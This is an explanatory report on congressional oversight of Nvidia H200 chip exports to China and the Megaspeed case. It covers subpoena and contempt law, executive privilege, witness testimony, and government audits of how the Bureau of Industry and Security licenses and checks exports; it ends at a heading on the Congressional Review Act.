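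The senators asked each office to preserve licensing decisions, enforcement files and records of what each department had advised. They also asked for the preservation of notes and transcripts of calls between Huang and President Trump, and documents about the transfer of the Megaspeed case from Commerce to the Justice Department. They wanted each office to confirm in writing by 17 November that it had told its staff to keep the records. Ron Wyden and Richard Neal sent Lutnick their own preservation request a day later, as part of their inquiry into whether the 25 percent charge on H200s is an illegal export tax.

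A preservation letter has no legal force of its own, and an official can decline to confirm anything. But the Federal Records Act already forbids officials to destroy government records without authorization, and anyone who corruptly obstructs a congressional inquiry can go to prison for up to five years. Someone prosecuted for deleting messages after receiving such a letter would have trouble claiming that he did not know Congress was interested in them.

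The letters may matter more for companies, which the Federal Records Act doesn't cover and which often delete old email on a schedule. On 1 December Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of Senate Banking, sent preservation demands to Nvidia, Megaspeed and Super Micro Computer, an American server maker, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Commerce Secy Howard Lutnick will testify on NVIDIA exports* (2026). *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026) shows that two days later Scott told Huang in person to keep everything related to the matter, "no matter how tangential." Nvidia and Super Micro have good reason to comply, but Megaspeed is in Singapore, where Congress has no practical way to enforce its demands.

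### What a subpoena can reach

If requests fail, a committee can issue a subpoena. The Constitution does not mention this power, but in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927) the Supreme Court inferred it from Congress's power to make laws. The case was rather like the Megaspeed inquiry. The Senate was investigating why the Justice Department under Attorney General Harry Daugherty had failed to prosecute wrongdoing, and it subpoenaed his brother, an Ohio banker, who refused to appear. The Court ruled for the Senate because Congress could legislate on how the department did its work and needed information to write such laws.

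Congress must also have a legislative purpose when it compels testimony. In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), the Court threw out the conviction of a union organizer who had refused to name former associates to a House committee. It held that Congress has no power to expose people merely for the sake of exposure, and that a witness is entitled to know how a question relates to the subject of the inquiry.

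Members seem to have anticipated the need to show a legislative purpose. Warren and Coons wrote that they wanted the records for oversight and for "consideration of legislation" on export controls. In her opening statement on 3 December, Warren said the main questions were about Nvidia's sales and why the government had allowed them, rather than about Huang's private life. With several chip bills competing for a place in the annual defense bill, a court would have little trouble finding a legislative purpose. Questions about the relationship are easiest to defend when they concern chips, Chinese intelligence or access to officials.

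A company usually can't sue a committee to stop a subpoena. In *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution protects members of Congress from such suits when they are doing legislative work. Nvidia would have to refuse to comply first, then make its arguments when the Senate tried to punish it.

#### Conversations with the president

Executive privilege is the main legal obstacle when the witness is an official. In *United States v. Nixon* (1974), the Supreme Court recognized that presidents may keep some communications confidential but ordered Nixon to hand over his tapes for a criminal trial. The federal appeals court in Washington denied a Senate committee some of the same tapes, holding that the committee had not shown they were critical to its work, partly because the House already had copies for its impeachment inquiry.

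Courts protect a president's discussions with close advisers more strongly than debates inside a department. A memo in which BIS staff argued about Megaspeed would therefore be easier to obtain than Lutnick's account of what he told Trump. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) stops officials from citing business confidentiality to withhold information from Congress, but that clause doesn't settle either case.

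Nvidia cannot claim executive privilege, which belongs to the president, so the company is a useful witness against the government. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang told senators that Trump had called him twice during his short absence from the company, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about his return. A cabinet secretary might well have refused to discuss the calls or the offer.

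#### Secrets and criminal cases

Members of Congress can receive classified information without the clearance process required of their staff, but the executive branch largely decides which committees see the most sensitive material. Axios reported that a highly classified memo warning about Huang's relationship had reached Lutnick. Lutnick could decline to discuss it in an open hearing, and senators would then have to continue in a closed one. Brian Fitzpatrick, a Republican on House Intelligence, said many of the important questions for Huang belonged in a secure room. A classified session was planned for 10 December, according to the CBS transcript *Face The Nation 12-06-2026* (Christopher, 2026).

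A criminal investigation does not stop Congress from asking questions. In the 1920s, Harry Sinclair, the head of an oil company, refused to answer a Senate committee's questions about government oil leases, arguing that the matter was in the courts. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction for refusing in 1929, and he went to jail.

Huang could still refuse to answer if a truthful answer might incriminate him, a right Nvidia lacks as a corporation. A committee can compel a witness to testify by obtaining immunity for them, which takes a two-thirds vote and a court order, but that can ruin a prosecution. Oliver North testified to Congress under immunity about secret arms sales to Iran, and an appeals court later set aside his convictions because his testimony might have influenced witnesses at his trial. The risk to Nvidia looks limited for now. Federal prosecutors have subpoenaed the company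 as a witness in smuggling cases and are not treating it as their focus, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

The Megaspeed investigation may have become harder for Congress to oversee when it moved from Commerce to the Justice Department, which normally refuses to give Congress files from an open case. ECRA gives committees a right to information that BIS obtains in its investigations, but no equivalent clause covers prosecutors' files. Gregory Meeks and Sydney Kamlager-Dove, both Democrats on House Foreign Affairs, asked Lutnick on 19 November when and why the case had moved. The move could have been routine, since BIS cannot bring criminal charges itself.

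### Lutnick's changing answer

Lutnick changed his position several times in three weeks:

- On 12 November Scott invited him to testify at a hearing on 10 December. CBS reported the next day that he had agreed, according to EconoTimes' *Lutnick Agrees to Testify Dec. 10 on Nvidia Chip Export Case* (2026).
- He then backed out. On 1 December Scott called this "troubling and potentially telling" and said he was prepared to compel him. Late that night a White House official said that Lutnick would accept a new date.
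- On 2 December the committee announced a sworn, transcribed interview on 17 December instead of a public hearing. CNBC reported that it would take place behind closed doors, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Lutnick looks forward to ‘clearing the air’ on Nvidia on 17 December*.
- By that night he had agreed to testify in public. "I have nothing to hide," he wrote on X.

During Huang's hearing on 3 December, Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, moved to authorize a subpoena for Lutnick rather than rely on his word. "He reneged and then re-upped," Tillis explained (Shalev, 2026, *Lutnick Must Answer for Nvidia*). The committee approved the motion by voice vote with no audible opposition (Lotz and Pantazi, 2026, *Senate panel authorizes Lutnick subpoena if he skips hearing*). If Lutnick fails to appear on 17 December, Scott can issue the subpoena without another vote.

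Lutnick reversed himself and agreed to appear at a hearing less than two days after Scott, a Republican chairman with a majority behind him, threatened a subpoena. Moolenaar, a Republican with similar complaints, had written to Lutnick about chips for more than a year without getting a change in policy. But appearing at a hearing is a smaller concession than reversing a sale. The White House also helped arrange the new date, so Scott was not forcing Lutnick to defy the president.

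On 4 December, Trump called the committee's vote "somewhat insulting" and added, "Let them issue the subpoena." He did not give up executive privilege by saying this, but it would be awkward for him to claim later that the Constitution lets Lutnick refuse to appear at all. A dispute over individual answers is more likely, especially answers about what Lutnick and Trump said to each other.

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, asked Scott and her own chairman, Ted Cruz, to hold the hearing jointly, according to the committee's *Cantwell Requests Senate Banking & Commerce Committees Jointly Convene Public Hearing* (2026). She argued that Congress should examine the sales the Commerce Department had authorized as well as the smuggling.

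### What the testimony established

Huang had long denied that anyone was smuggling Nvidia's advanced chips into China. On 3 December he told senators that he now believed it was happening. He maintained that Nvidia had followed the rules and could not control where its chips went after they entered the supply chain.

His testimony also helps date the government's delay. According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), Huang said Nvidia learned that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips at Megaspeed's data centers, and put Megaspeed on a "no-sell" list in June 2025. The other dates below come from a joint statement by the Commerce and Justice Departments, Teter's testimony and press reports.

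| Date | What happened | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commerce begins investigating Megaspeed | Joint statement |
| May 2025 | Commerce investigators ask Nvidia for records | Joint statement |
| June 2025 | US and Singaporean officials inspect a Megaspeed site and interview Alice Huang, then its chief executive | Joint statement |
| June 2025 | Nvidia stops selling to Megaspeed | Huang's testimony |
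| August 2025 | Teter contacts the BIS investigators | Press reports; Teter confirms making contact |
| Late 2025 | The case goes to the Justice Department | Axios |
| 23 November 2026 | BIS adds Megaspeed to the Entity List, its trade blacklist | BIS action |

Nvidia had a strong commercial reason to keep Megaspeed, a customer that spent billions, but cut it off about 17 months before the government restricted it. The government's delay did less harm if Nvidia stuck to that decision, but an Entity List entry would also have applied to server makers and other American suppliers.

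Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said publicly that Treasury, State and Defense had for months favored listing Megaspeed, and that Commerce "has the pen," according to the Associated Press' *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Cabinet secretaries rarely give Congress this kind of evidence against one another, though Bessent also had an interest in keeping the blame away from his own department.

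#### Did Nvidia influence the investigation?

The New York Times reported that Teter indicated he had Kessler's authorization when he contacted the BIS investigators in August 2025. A Commerce official told Newsweek that Kessler had not explicitly authorized the contact beforehand, and that Kessler instructed the investigators to handle the case "strictly by the book" when they told him about it.

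Teter testified that he made contact after learning that Singapore authorities had questioned Alice Huang. He said he wanted to know what was going on and whether Nvidia could provide information. He did not believe he had encouraged or discouraged Commerce from putting Megaspeed on the Entity List.

These accounts could describe either an improper favor or a lawyer making a routine call about an important customer. The case moved to the Justice Department some months after the contact, but the timing doesn't prove that Nvidia caused the transfer. The word "explicitly" in the Commerce official's account leaves open whether Kessler had encouraged Teter in some other way, and only Kessler can clear that up.

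Mast went much further in an interview with Axios, relayed by Raw Story, accusing Kessler of doing all he could to get Nvidia around the rules and calling him "the one that's guilty in all of this." The public testimony doesn't establish that. Commerce replied that Kessler had made export controls "stronger than ever before" and that Lutnick had full confidence in him.

The freeze on Entity List additions that began in October 2025 may explain some of the delay. If it also held up the Megaspeed listing, Nvidia may have had little to do with the delay, and senators should ask Lutnick who ordered the freeze and whether it had exceptions for smuggling cases.

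#### Who saw the rules in advance?

Teter may have given the most important testimony about licensing, but it reached the public secondhand. Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, said Teter had told the House that he had direct access to shape Commerce's export rules before they came out and had shared draft directives with Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance.

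BIS used ECRA's exemption from public comment for the H200 rule. If Kim's account is accurate, and the company that stood to gain most could comment on drafts and show them to its Chinese customers, it would be hard to justify that exemption by a need for speed or secrecy. However, agencies do consult companies about technical rules, and Kim did not say which rules Teter had seen. The House released the transcript of Teter's interview on 7 December, so other members can check Kim's account against it.

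The witnesses explained little about why BIS approved the nearly 880,000 chips in the license summary that Mast published. Huang and Teter could explain what Nvidia asked for, but not what the Defense Department had recommended or why Commerce approved the chips, so the inquiry still needs answers from Lutnick and Kessler.

### Closed doors in the House

During the inquiry, the Senate Banking Committee questioned Huang for about three hours at *Protecting America's AI Advantage*, which the committee's notice describes as an open session. House members questioned him in private for much longer.

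On 30 November, Republicans removed the House Intelligence Committee from the interview, although its chairman had signed the letters. This excluded both the Republican chairman, Rick Crawford, and the senior Democrat, Jim Himes, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *House Intel Removed From Jensen Huang Hearing* (2026). Democrats said their party had no part in the decision (Solender and Curi, *House Democrats fume as GOP cuts Intelligence Committee out*, 2026). They protested publicly on the morning of the interview (St. George, *Democrats object to NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang’s closed-door interview on Capitol Hill*, 2026).

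Some Republicans also objected. Mike Turner of Ohio contrasted the open Senate hearing with a House proceeding closed to all but a few members, according to ChinaTechNews. He blamed top-down leadership and said the few members who did learn things were taking that knowledge with them when they left Congress. Don Bacon of Nebraska said Republicans had, "by and large," been a rubber stamp for two years, and that losing the election had made them reconsider.

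There are good arguments for a private interview. Staff lawyers can follow one subject for an hour, while senators at a hearing take short turns and often use them to make speeches. Mast thought Teter had been very forthcoming in the private interview, which also produced the details about draft rules. But for five days, other members had to rely on what participants chose to tell them. The House could keep most of the benefits by releasing transcripts quickly, with classified passages removed.

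### From contempt to court

If a witness ignores a subpoena, the committee can recommend holding the person in contempt, and the full House or Senate then votes. Contempt of Congress is a crime punishable by one month to one year in jail. By statute, the US attorney in Washington has a "duty" to put the case before a grand jury, but the Justice Department treats that as a choice.

In 1984, Justice Department lawyers concluded that the department should not prosecute an official for withholding information over which the president has claimed executive privilege, and that is still its policy. The House held Attorney General Eric Holder in contempt in 2012 and Attorney General Merrick Garland in 2024, and the department prosecuted neither. In 2019 the House held Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross and Attorney General William Barr in contempt over documents about a census question. President Trump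 had claimed privilege over the documents, and the department did not prosecute either man.

In 1975 a House subcommittee subpoenaed an earlier Commerce Secretary, Rogers Morton, for reports that exporters had filed about Arab demands to boycott Israel. He refused, citing the confidentiality clause in the export law of the time. The subcommittee voted 10 to 5 in November to find him in contempt, and he handed over the reports in December, before the full committee had voted. Congress later rewrote the clause so that officials could not use it to withhold such reports from Congress. Unlike Ross, however, Morton did not have a presidential claim of privilege to protect him.

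Congress can also ask a court to order compliance, but this is slow when the president supports the witness. The House subpoenaed Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel, in April 2019, and he did not answer questions until June 2021, after Trump had left office. A statute lets the Senate bring such lawsuits, but not against executive officials who refuse on grounds that the administration has authorized. Senate Banking could therefore use it against Nvidia's directors, whom Scott and Warren have said they may subpoena, but not against Lutnick if the White House backed him. Each chamber can also itself arrest people for contempt, but neither has done so since the 1930s.

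#### What Nvidia and Lutnick each have to lose

Neither executive privilege nor the 1984 policy would protect an Nvidia executive who defied a subpoena. In September 2024 the Senate voted unanimously to hold Ralph de la Torre in criminal contempt after he ignored a subpoena about the collapse of his hospital company, Steward Health Care. He left his job as chief executive within days. The Justice Department could still decline to prosecute an executive the president likes, but the Senate could sue without the department's help.

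Nvidia's larger risks are outside court. Congress can restrict its exports, and members of both parties were already proposing to do so. Investors and foreign governments would also draw conclusions if the company refused to cooperate. On 7 December Mast and Moolenaar said there were "real questions" about whether Nvidia had basic systems for complying with export controls. Cooperating gives the company a chance to answer them. Mast also said, however, that he had found no "criminal smoking gun" against Huang.

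Lutnick is safer from prosecution while Trump supports him, and a White House official told Newsweek on 7 December that the president had complete confidence in him. His risks are mainly political. Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat in line to chair the Senate subcommittee that funds Commerce, has said he is prepared to withhold money from the department. Other members have raised the possibility of removing Lutnick's authority over export controls or removing him from office.

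Lutnick also has less to gain from delay than officials usually do. Subpoenas from a House committee expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, though the new Democratic majority can issue its own. The Senate is a continuing body, so a subpoena Scott issued in December could remain in force under a Democratic chair. Federal prosecutors generally have five years to bring a contempt charge, so the administration that takes office in January 2029 could still prosecute a refusal from December 2026, unless Trump had pardoned him first.

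## What have government auditors found about export licensing to China?

Auditors have found little evidence that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) breaks its own rules when it approves exports to China. But for more than twenty years they have criticized how BIS checks on goods after they arrive, and how little the government knows about whether its controls work. Most of these findings come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, and from the Commerce Department's inspector general. As of early December 2026, neither appears to have published an audit of the H200 licenses.

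### How a review starts

Congress can order a GAO review by law, and committee leaders can request one by letter. GAO gives priority to reviews required by law. A request needs no vote, so the minority can make one almost as easily as the majority. GAO sent Chuck Schumer its 2024 review of the chip rules when he was Senate majority leader, and its 2025 review of BIS when he was minority leader.

GAO has a statutory right to see agency records, and the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) bars officials from withholding licensing files from it on grounds of confidentiality. GAO can sue an agency that refuses, but it almost never does. In 2002 a federal judge dismissed its suit for the records of Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force, and GAO did not appeal. An agency can also give GAO less than it asks for. When GAO asked BIS how it had calculated its staffing needs, BIS described a planning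 model but did not supply it, and GAO could do little more than report the omission.

The inspector general works inside the Commerce Department and may examine any of its programs (Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, 2026). The office chooses most of its own subjects but also considers requests from Congress. By law, it must keep both the Secretary and Congress "fully and currently informed" of problems (Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, *FY 2026 Work Plan*, 2026).

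The inspector general is in a more awkward position than GAO. The president appoints inspectors general with the Senate's consent and can remove them. The law requires him to give Congress 30 days' notice and his reasons, but President Trump dismissed more than a dozen of them in January 2025 without that notice. In March 2026 Commerce had no confirmed inspector general, and Duane Townsend signed the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026) as an official "performing the duties" of the job. The office still seems willing to criticize BIS, since it published two sharply critical audits of the bureau in the next three months.

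### Do the approvals follow the rules?

In September 2024, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2024) published the most reassuring audit, which examined how BIS approved licenses for China. Its auditors reviewed 76 of 17,801 approved applications and found none that BIS had approved against the rules, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Can Better Minimize Risk of Unauthorized Releases to China, Report Says*.

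Finding no errors in the 76 approvals makes widespread rule-breaking unlikely, but the sample is small. Even if the auditors had picked it at random, the result would be consistent with errors in up to about 4 percent of all the approvals, or some 700 licenses.

Nine months earlier, Michael McCaul had complained in his review of BIS that the agency approved nearly every license application. Both conclusions can be right, because McCaul thought the rules were too permissive, while the auditors checked whether officials had followed them.

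The inspector general did find a gap in BIS's chip rules, which left "deemed exports" out of some licensing requirements. When an American company shares controlled technology with a foreign citizen in the United States, the government normally deems this an export to that person's country. In October 2023, the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General warned in *Excluding Deemed Exports and Reexports from 15 C.F.R. § 742.6(a)(6)* that technology for advanced chips could reach China's military through this gap. In the 2024 audit, the office still thought BIS had not minimized the risk of unauthorized releases to China.

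#### Does anyone know whether the controls work?

In 2002, GAO reviewed sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Officials said their practice was to keep China two generations behind the state of the art, but GAO found no such limit in the export regulations. Officials approved most of the exports anyway. Neither Commerce nor Defense had recently studied how the sales affected national security or the economy, although a 1985 Defense Department directive called for an annual assessment of technology transfers. GAO recommended that the departments do the analysis and reconsider the policy based on the results.

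More than two decades later, two senators asked GAO to answer that kind of question for AI chips. Maggie Hassan and Mitt Romney, who led a Senate subcommittee on emerging threats, requested a study of how effective the October 2022 chip controls and their later amendments were, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Senators Request GAO Report on Effectiveness of Export Controls on Semiconductors*.

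GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls*, published in December 2024, describes how BIS wrote and enforced the rules. The auditors stated that they had not assessed whether the rules achieved their objectives, and they made no recommendations. They interviewed officials at seven departments, representatives of four chip companies and two industry associations, and an outside lawyer, and they analyzed BIS's summaries of 145 public comments. These were good sources on the burden of compliance but poor ones on what the Chinese military could no longer buy.

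GAO sorted the companies' complaints into ten groups. Some said two engineers could read the same technical rule in completely different ways. Others said foreign competitors faced no equivalent controls. BIS and an industry association told the auditors that companies had redesigned chips to fall slightly below the limits.

The review also recorded that BIS issued the three main chip rules of 2022 and 2023 as "interim final" rules, which took effect before the public comment period ended. BIS said it did this to avoid stockpiling, and it later used the comments to clarify and revise the rules. Auditors who review the January 2026 H200 rule will have no public comments to draw on.

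### What do the other agencies see?

The Departments of Defense, State and Energy review license applications partly to catch risks that BIS has missed. In its June 2025 report, GAO found that they often lacked the information to do so.

BIS processes applications in an unclassified computer system and sends them to the other departments through a classified system that the Defense Department runs. BIS also writes reports on how risky a foreign buyer seems, but it keeps them on a separate classified website that only a limited number of people at the other departments can open. Energy Department officials said they sometimes did not know that a report on a buyer existed.

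Some reviewers used an inefficient method to get more information from BIS: they recommended denying an application to trigger the formal dispute process, when BIS shares more. This matters for anyone who obtains the departments' recommendations on H200 sales, because some recommendations to deny a license may have been attempts to get more information.

GAO also found that BIS had removed conditions from licenses after the departments had agreed on them. Defense officials identified seven cases. They had discovered the changes by chance, while searching old licenses for precedents. BIS gave these explanations:

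- On three licenses it removed conditions that repeated assurances the exporter had already given.
- On two it removed conditions about goods or uses that were not part of the sale.
- On the other two it said it had ultimately imposed conditions.

BIS relied on a memo it had sent to the other departments in 2014. Defense officials replied that the memo did not let BIS act alone, and that it was unclear whether their department had ever agreed to it. BIS decided the removed conditions were redundant without asking the people who had insisted on them, though it may well have been right. The seven cases came to light by accident, so they don't show how often this happened. Nvidia has defended its H200 approvals by pointing to their "strict conditions." A committee could test this defense by comparing the conditions the departments agreed on with those in the licenses BIS issued.

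#### More applications, the same number of staff

BIS's budget roughly doubled between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, a 52 percent increase after inflation. Very little of that growth went to the part of the bureau that handles licenses.

| | 2013 | Latest year GAO reported |
|---|---|---|
| License applications processed | 24,782 | 37,943 (2023) |
| Positions in export administration, which handles licensing | 217 | 218 (2024) |
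| Positions in enforcement | 171 | 247 (2024) |
| End-use checks worldwide | 1,033 | 1,509 (2023) |
| All funded positions | 403 | 585 (2024) |

More than half of the new positions went to an office that BIS set up to keep risky foreign technology out of American communications networks. About 9 percent of the bureau's positions were vacant at the end of fiscal 2024.

GAO criticized BIS for not knowing whether it needed more licensing officers. These figures do not prove that it did, because better software or simpler applications could have made up the difference. BIS had last made a long-term staffing plan in 2016 and had stopped mentioning that plan in its budget requests after fiscal 2017. BIS officials reasonably objected that unpredictable budgets from Congress discouraged them from planning more than a year ahead.

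BIS told GAO it had sent Congress ten reports on emerging and foundational technologies since 2018. ECRA requires one at least every 180 days, so about a dozen should have been due by then.

In June 2025 the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General published *BIS Needs to Improve Its Incident Response Capabilities to Handle Sophisticated Cyberattacks* (2025), an evaluation of how BIS detects and responds to cyberattacks. According to FedScoop's *Watchdog*, the testers caused extensive simulated damage, and BIS could not detect and respond to such threats effectively. The office made 13 recommendations. Weak defenses could expose the trade secrets in license applications.

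### What happens after the goods arrive?

BIS checks on foreign buyers by visiting them. An officer may visit before BIS issues a license, to find out whether the buyer is legitimate, or after the goods have shipped, to check whether they are still there and how the buyer is using them. BIS rates a check as favorable, unfavorable or, if the officer could not complete it, "unverified." GAO was already studying visits after shipment, called post-shipment verifications, in 2004 for members of Congress worried about China and India.

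In 2008 GAO examined the validated end-user program, which let selected Chinese companies receive certain controlled goods, including chipmaking equipment, without a license for each shipment. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had asked for the review as an update of the 2002 report. According to eWeek's *GAO Seeks Suspension of High-Tech Export Program*, the program did not require post-shipment checks. Companies agreed to occasional reviews of their records and possible visits, but Commerce had no agreement with China allowing its staff to make the visits.

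FreightWaves' *GAO calls on Commerce to suspend VEU program* reported that Beijing had asked Commerce to approve no more companies until the two governments settled the terms. By June 2008, only one of the three approved companies in the chip industry had received anything under the VEU program. GAO recommended suspending it. Commerce "roundly rejected" the report, according to eWeek, and kept the program. BIS was still using it in 2025, when it decided to withdraw VEU status from chip plants in China owned by the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix.

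#### 642 checks in five years

The most detailed figures on China are in the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), published on 23 June. The auditors examined what happened to every post-shipment check that BIS approved for China and Hong Kong over five fiscal years.

| Fiscal year | Exports to China and Hong Kong | Post-shipment checks approved |
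|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 |
| **Total** | **9,349,553** | **642** |

The 174 checks amount to one for roughly every 14,600 exports. This ratio makes BIS look worse than it should because the exports include many harmless goods that need no license. BIS made this objection to a similar comparison in another audit, using farm products as an example. A comparison with licensed shipments would be more useful, but the inspector general did not provide one. Still, 174 is a small number of checks for all the controlled goods that went to China and Hong Kong in a year.

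The increase in 2023 probably happened because China ended its pandemic restrictions and because BIS had announced in October 2022 that it would restrict exports to companies whose governments blocked checks. If the threat helped, the United States has some leverage over access, even though its officers need Beijing's cooperation to visit a Chinese company.

Of the 642 checks, 99 were still open in BIS's computer system, and for 23 of those nobody had made the visit. The 23 involved goods worth $1.75 million. The inspector general removed descriptions of the goods from the public version at BIS's request, so outsiders cannot judge how dangerous the goods were.

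Staff had made the visits for most of the other 76 checks but had not finished rating them and sending the results to a supervisor. BIS's guidance allows ten days for this after a favorable check and five after an unfavorable one. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year. As a result, BIS had not added the Chinese parties in 13 unfavorable checks to the watch list it uses to screen future license applications. In five cases, staff had not opened a preliminary investigation.

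Managers did not know about any of this until the auditors told them. The system cannot send a reminder when a check is overdue, so a supervisor has to open each record and look. BIS had no plans to add reminders because it intended to replace the system.

Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler accepted both of the audit's recommendations but disputed its conclusion that BIS had not done enough to enforce controls on China. He argued that the visits were only one part of enforcement, which is reasonable, though the inspector general replied that BIS had no other primary way to verify that goods had not been diverted. He also argued that the administration was fixing "the last administration's weaknesses," which is only partly right because the records start in October 2019, during Trump's first term.

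#### How BIS chooses whom to visit

Seven weeks earlier, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General had published its *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), which covered checks related to Russia and Belarus. The audit is also relevant to China because the weaknesses it describes are in BIS's general process for choosing and recording checks.

The auditors interviewed the eight specialists who selected the checks. Most did not mention using the bureau's guide to high-risk shipments, and one had not heard of it. One searched shipments from the past 12 months, while another searched the past five years. They searched millions of records manually and with spreadsheets, which a senior BIS official compared to "finding a needle in a haystack."

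The auditors also reviewed the files on 157 checks. For 111 of them, the official system lacked shipping records or other evidence. For seven, the staff could not find any supporting documents, not even the officer's account of the visit.

BIS answered that it had few staff. Abroad, it had 11 export control officers and one analyst in ten locations, plus two agents who traveled from the United States. The audit does not give the number in China, but with 12 people in ten locations, most must have had only one. BIS also said that almost 20 percent of the checks had unfavorable results, which it took as a sign that it was choosing the right companies. This is some evidence of good targeting, but officers could not complete most of those checks, and only 38 of 676 checks, or about 6 percent, found signs of a violation.

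Congress has since funded more officers. They could be fairly effective at checking on AI chips, because one visit to a large data center might account for thousands of H200s, whereas smaller goods may be scattered among many buyers. But an officer could find all 75,000 of a company's licensed chips in place and still not know whether a military laboratory was renting time on them over the internet.

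### What became of the recommendations?

Neither GAO nor the inspector general can order BIS to do anything. GAO publishes the status of each recommendation on its website and follows up with the agency. Departments must also tell Congress in writing what they have done in response, normally within 180 days of the report. The inspector general asks for an action plan within 60 days.

| Review | What the auditors recommended | Commerce's reply | What followed |
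|---|---|---|---|
| GAO, 2008 | Suspend the validated end-user program | Rejected | The program continued |
| Inspector general, 2020 | Written procedures for selecting and reviewing checks, a way to confirm that selections met BIS's criteria, and a contingency plan for more monitoring | Agreed to write procedures | BIS wrote guides that covered only data entry |
| GAO, June 2025 | A staffing plan, full information for other departments, consultation before changing conditions, and agreed guidance on conditions | Agreed to all four | All four were still open in April 2026 |
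| Inspector general, May 2026 | Six changes to how BIS selects, records and follows up on checks | Agreed to four | The office considered one of the other two already met and asked BIS to reconsider its refusal of the last |
| Inspector general, June 2026 | Routine monitoring of checks by supervisors, with reports to the head of enforcement | Agreed to both | Action plan due in August 2026 |

Commerce accepted all of GAO's 2025 recommendations, but its agreement has meant little. According to GAO, Commerce said that December, about when its report to Congress was due, that it did not plan to respond further. The recommendation on consulting other departments before changing license conditions would have taken very little effort to carry out, and BIS was about to start approving H200 sales that depended on such conditions.

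BIS was asked to reconsider one recommendation in the May 2026 audit, that it work out how many high-risk shipments it needed to check. BIS argued that a target would push staff to rush. The inspector general replied that BIS already set yearly targets for checks in its performance plan. BIS is right that a quota can lead to careless visits, but without an estimate of how many checks are needed, neither the bureau nor Congress can tell whether 11 officers are too few.

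The auditors had more success with individual cases. BIS put 19 entities from the Russia checks on its watch list after the inspector general's staff asked whether they were on it. During the China audit, BIS responded to the 13 bad checks by adding the parties to the list, opening preliminary investigations of them, or both. These corrections were useful but depended on auditors examining the right files.

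The defense law for fiscal 2000 required the inspectors general of several departments, including Commerce, to audit controls on sensitive exports every year through 2007. Congress later required them to report on the status of their earlier recommendations too. In 2006 Commerce's inspector general concluded that controls on dual-use exports to China needed strengthening. After the requirement expired, the inspector general could decide how often to audit these controls. In 2020 the inspector general found problems with the selection of checks, and in 2026 many of the same problems remained.

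### What can an audit not settle?

An auditor measures what an agency did against a law, a regulation or a standard of good management. GAO could check whether BIS verified exporters' claims that H200 sales would not delay American orders, or whether the Defense Department saw the relevant intelligence before making its recommendations. It could also report that nobody had studied the effect on China's military, as it reported about chipmaking equipment in 2002. It would not normally tell a president that he was wrong to allow the sales. If BIS followed the January 2026 rule exactly, an audit like the one in 2024 would find no problems with its approvals.

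Audits are also slow. The newest checks in the June 2026 audit dated from September 2024, 21 months before publication. BIS spent three of those months commenting on a draft. Kessler confirmed the first H200 shipments in July 2026, and at the same pace an audit of that year's checks would appear around mid-2028. GAO's last two reviews of chip controls and BIS took ten and 16 months. If a new committee chair requested a review of the H200 in January 2027, it would probably arrive between November 2027 and May 2028. By then, most of the chips BIS had approved could already be in China.

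The Commerce Department inspector general's March 2026 work plan includes a review of whether BIS had adequate oversight of advanced AI chip exports to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The review does not cover exports to China. As of early November, the office's list of recent publications did not include it. The office had also said it would report separately if it found problems with how BIS selects checks on goods restricted from export to China.

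## Can Congress or the courts reverse a licensing decision once it is made?

Congress can reverse any chip licensing decision by passing a law, but as long as President Trump supports the sales, it would probably need enough votes to override his veto. Courts are unlikely to reverse one, because the companies best placed to sue want to keep selling and the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) bars most lawsuits over licensing. The Commerce Department can revoke an export license whenever it chooses.

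### Canceling a rule under the Congressional Review Act

The Congressional Review Act of 1996 gives Congress a fast way to cancel a federal agency's rule. The agency must send each new rule to both chambers and the Government Accountability Office (GAO) before it takes effect. Members then have about 60 days, not counting long recesses, to introduce a joint resolution of disapproval. If the resolution becomes law, the rule has no force, and the agency may not issue a substantially similar one unless a later law allows it, according to GAO's *FAQs on the Congressional Review Act*.

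The act's main advantage is in the Senate. If a committee has not acted on a resolution within 20 days, 30 senators can sign a petition to bring it to the floor. Opponents cannot filibuster it there (Heritage Foundation, 2024), so a simple majority can pass it. The House has no such procedure, and the president can veto the resolution like any other bill.

Because the president can veto a resolution canceling a rule, the act has in practice helped new presidents and friendly Congresses cancel the previous administration's rules. It has never forced a president to give up a policy of his own. GAO lists 43 rules canceled since 1996, none of them about export controls. In 42 of those cases, the rule was issued before the president who signed the resolution took office. The exception was a 2017 rule from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which an Obama appointee still ran.

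#### Does it cover the H200 rule?

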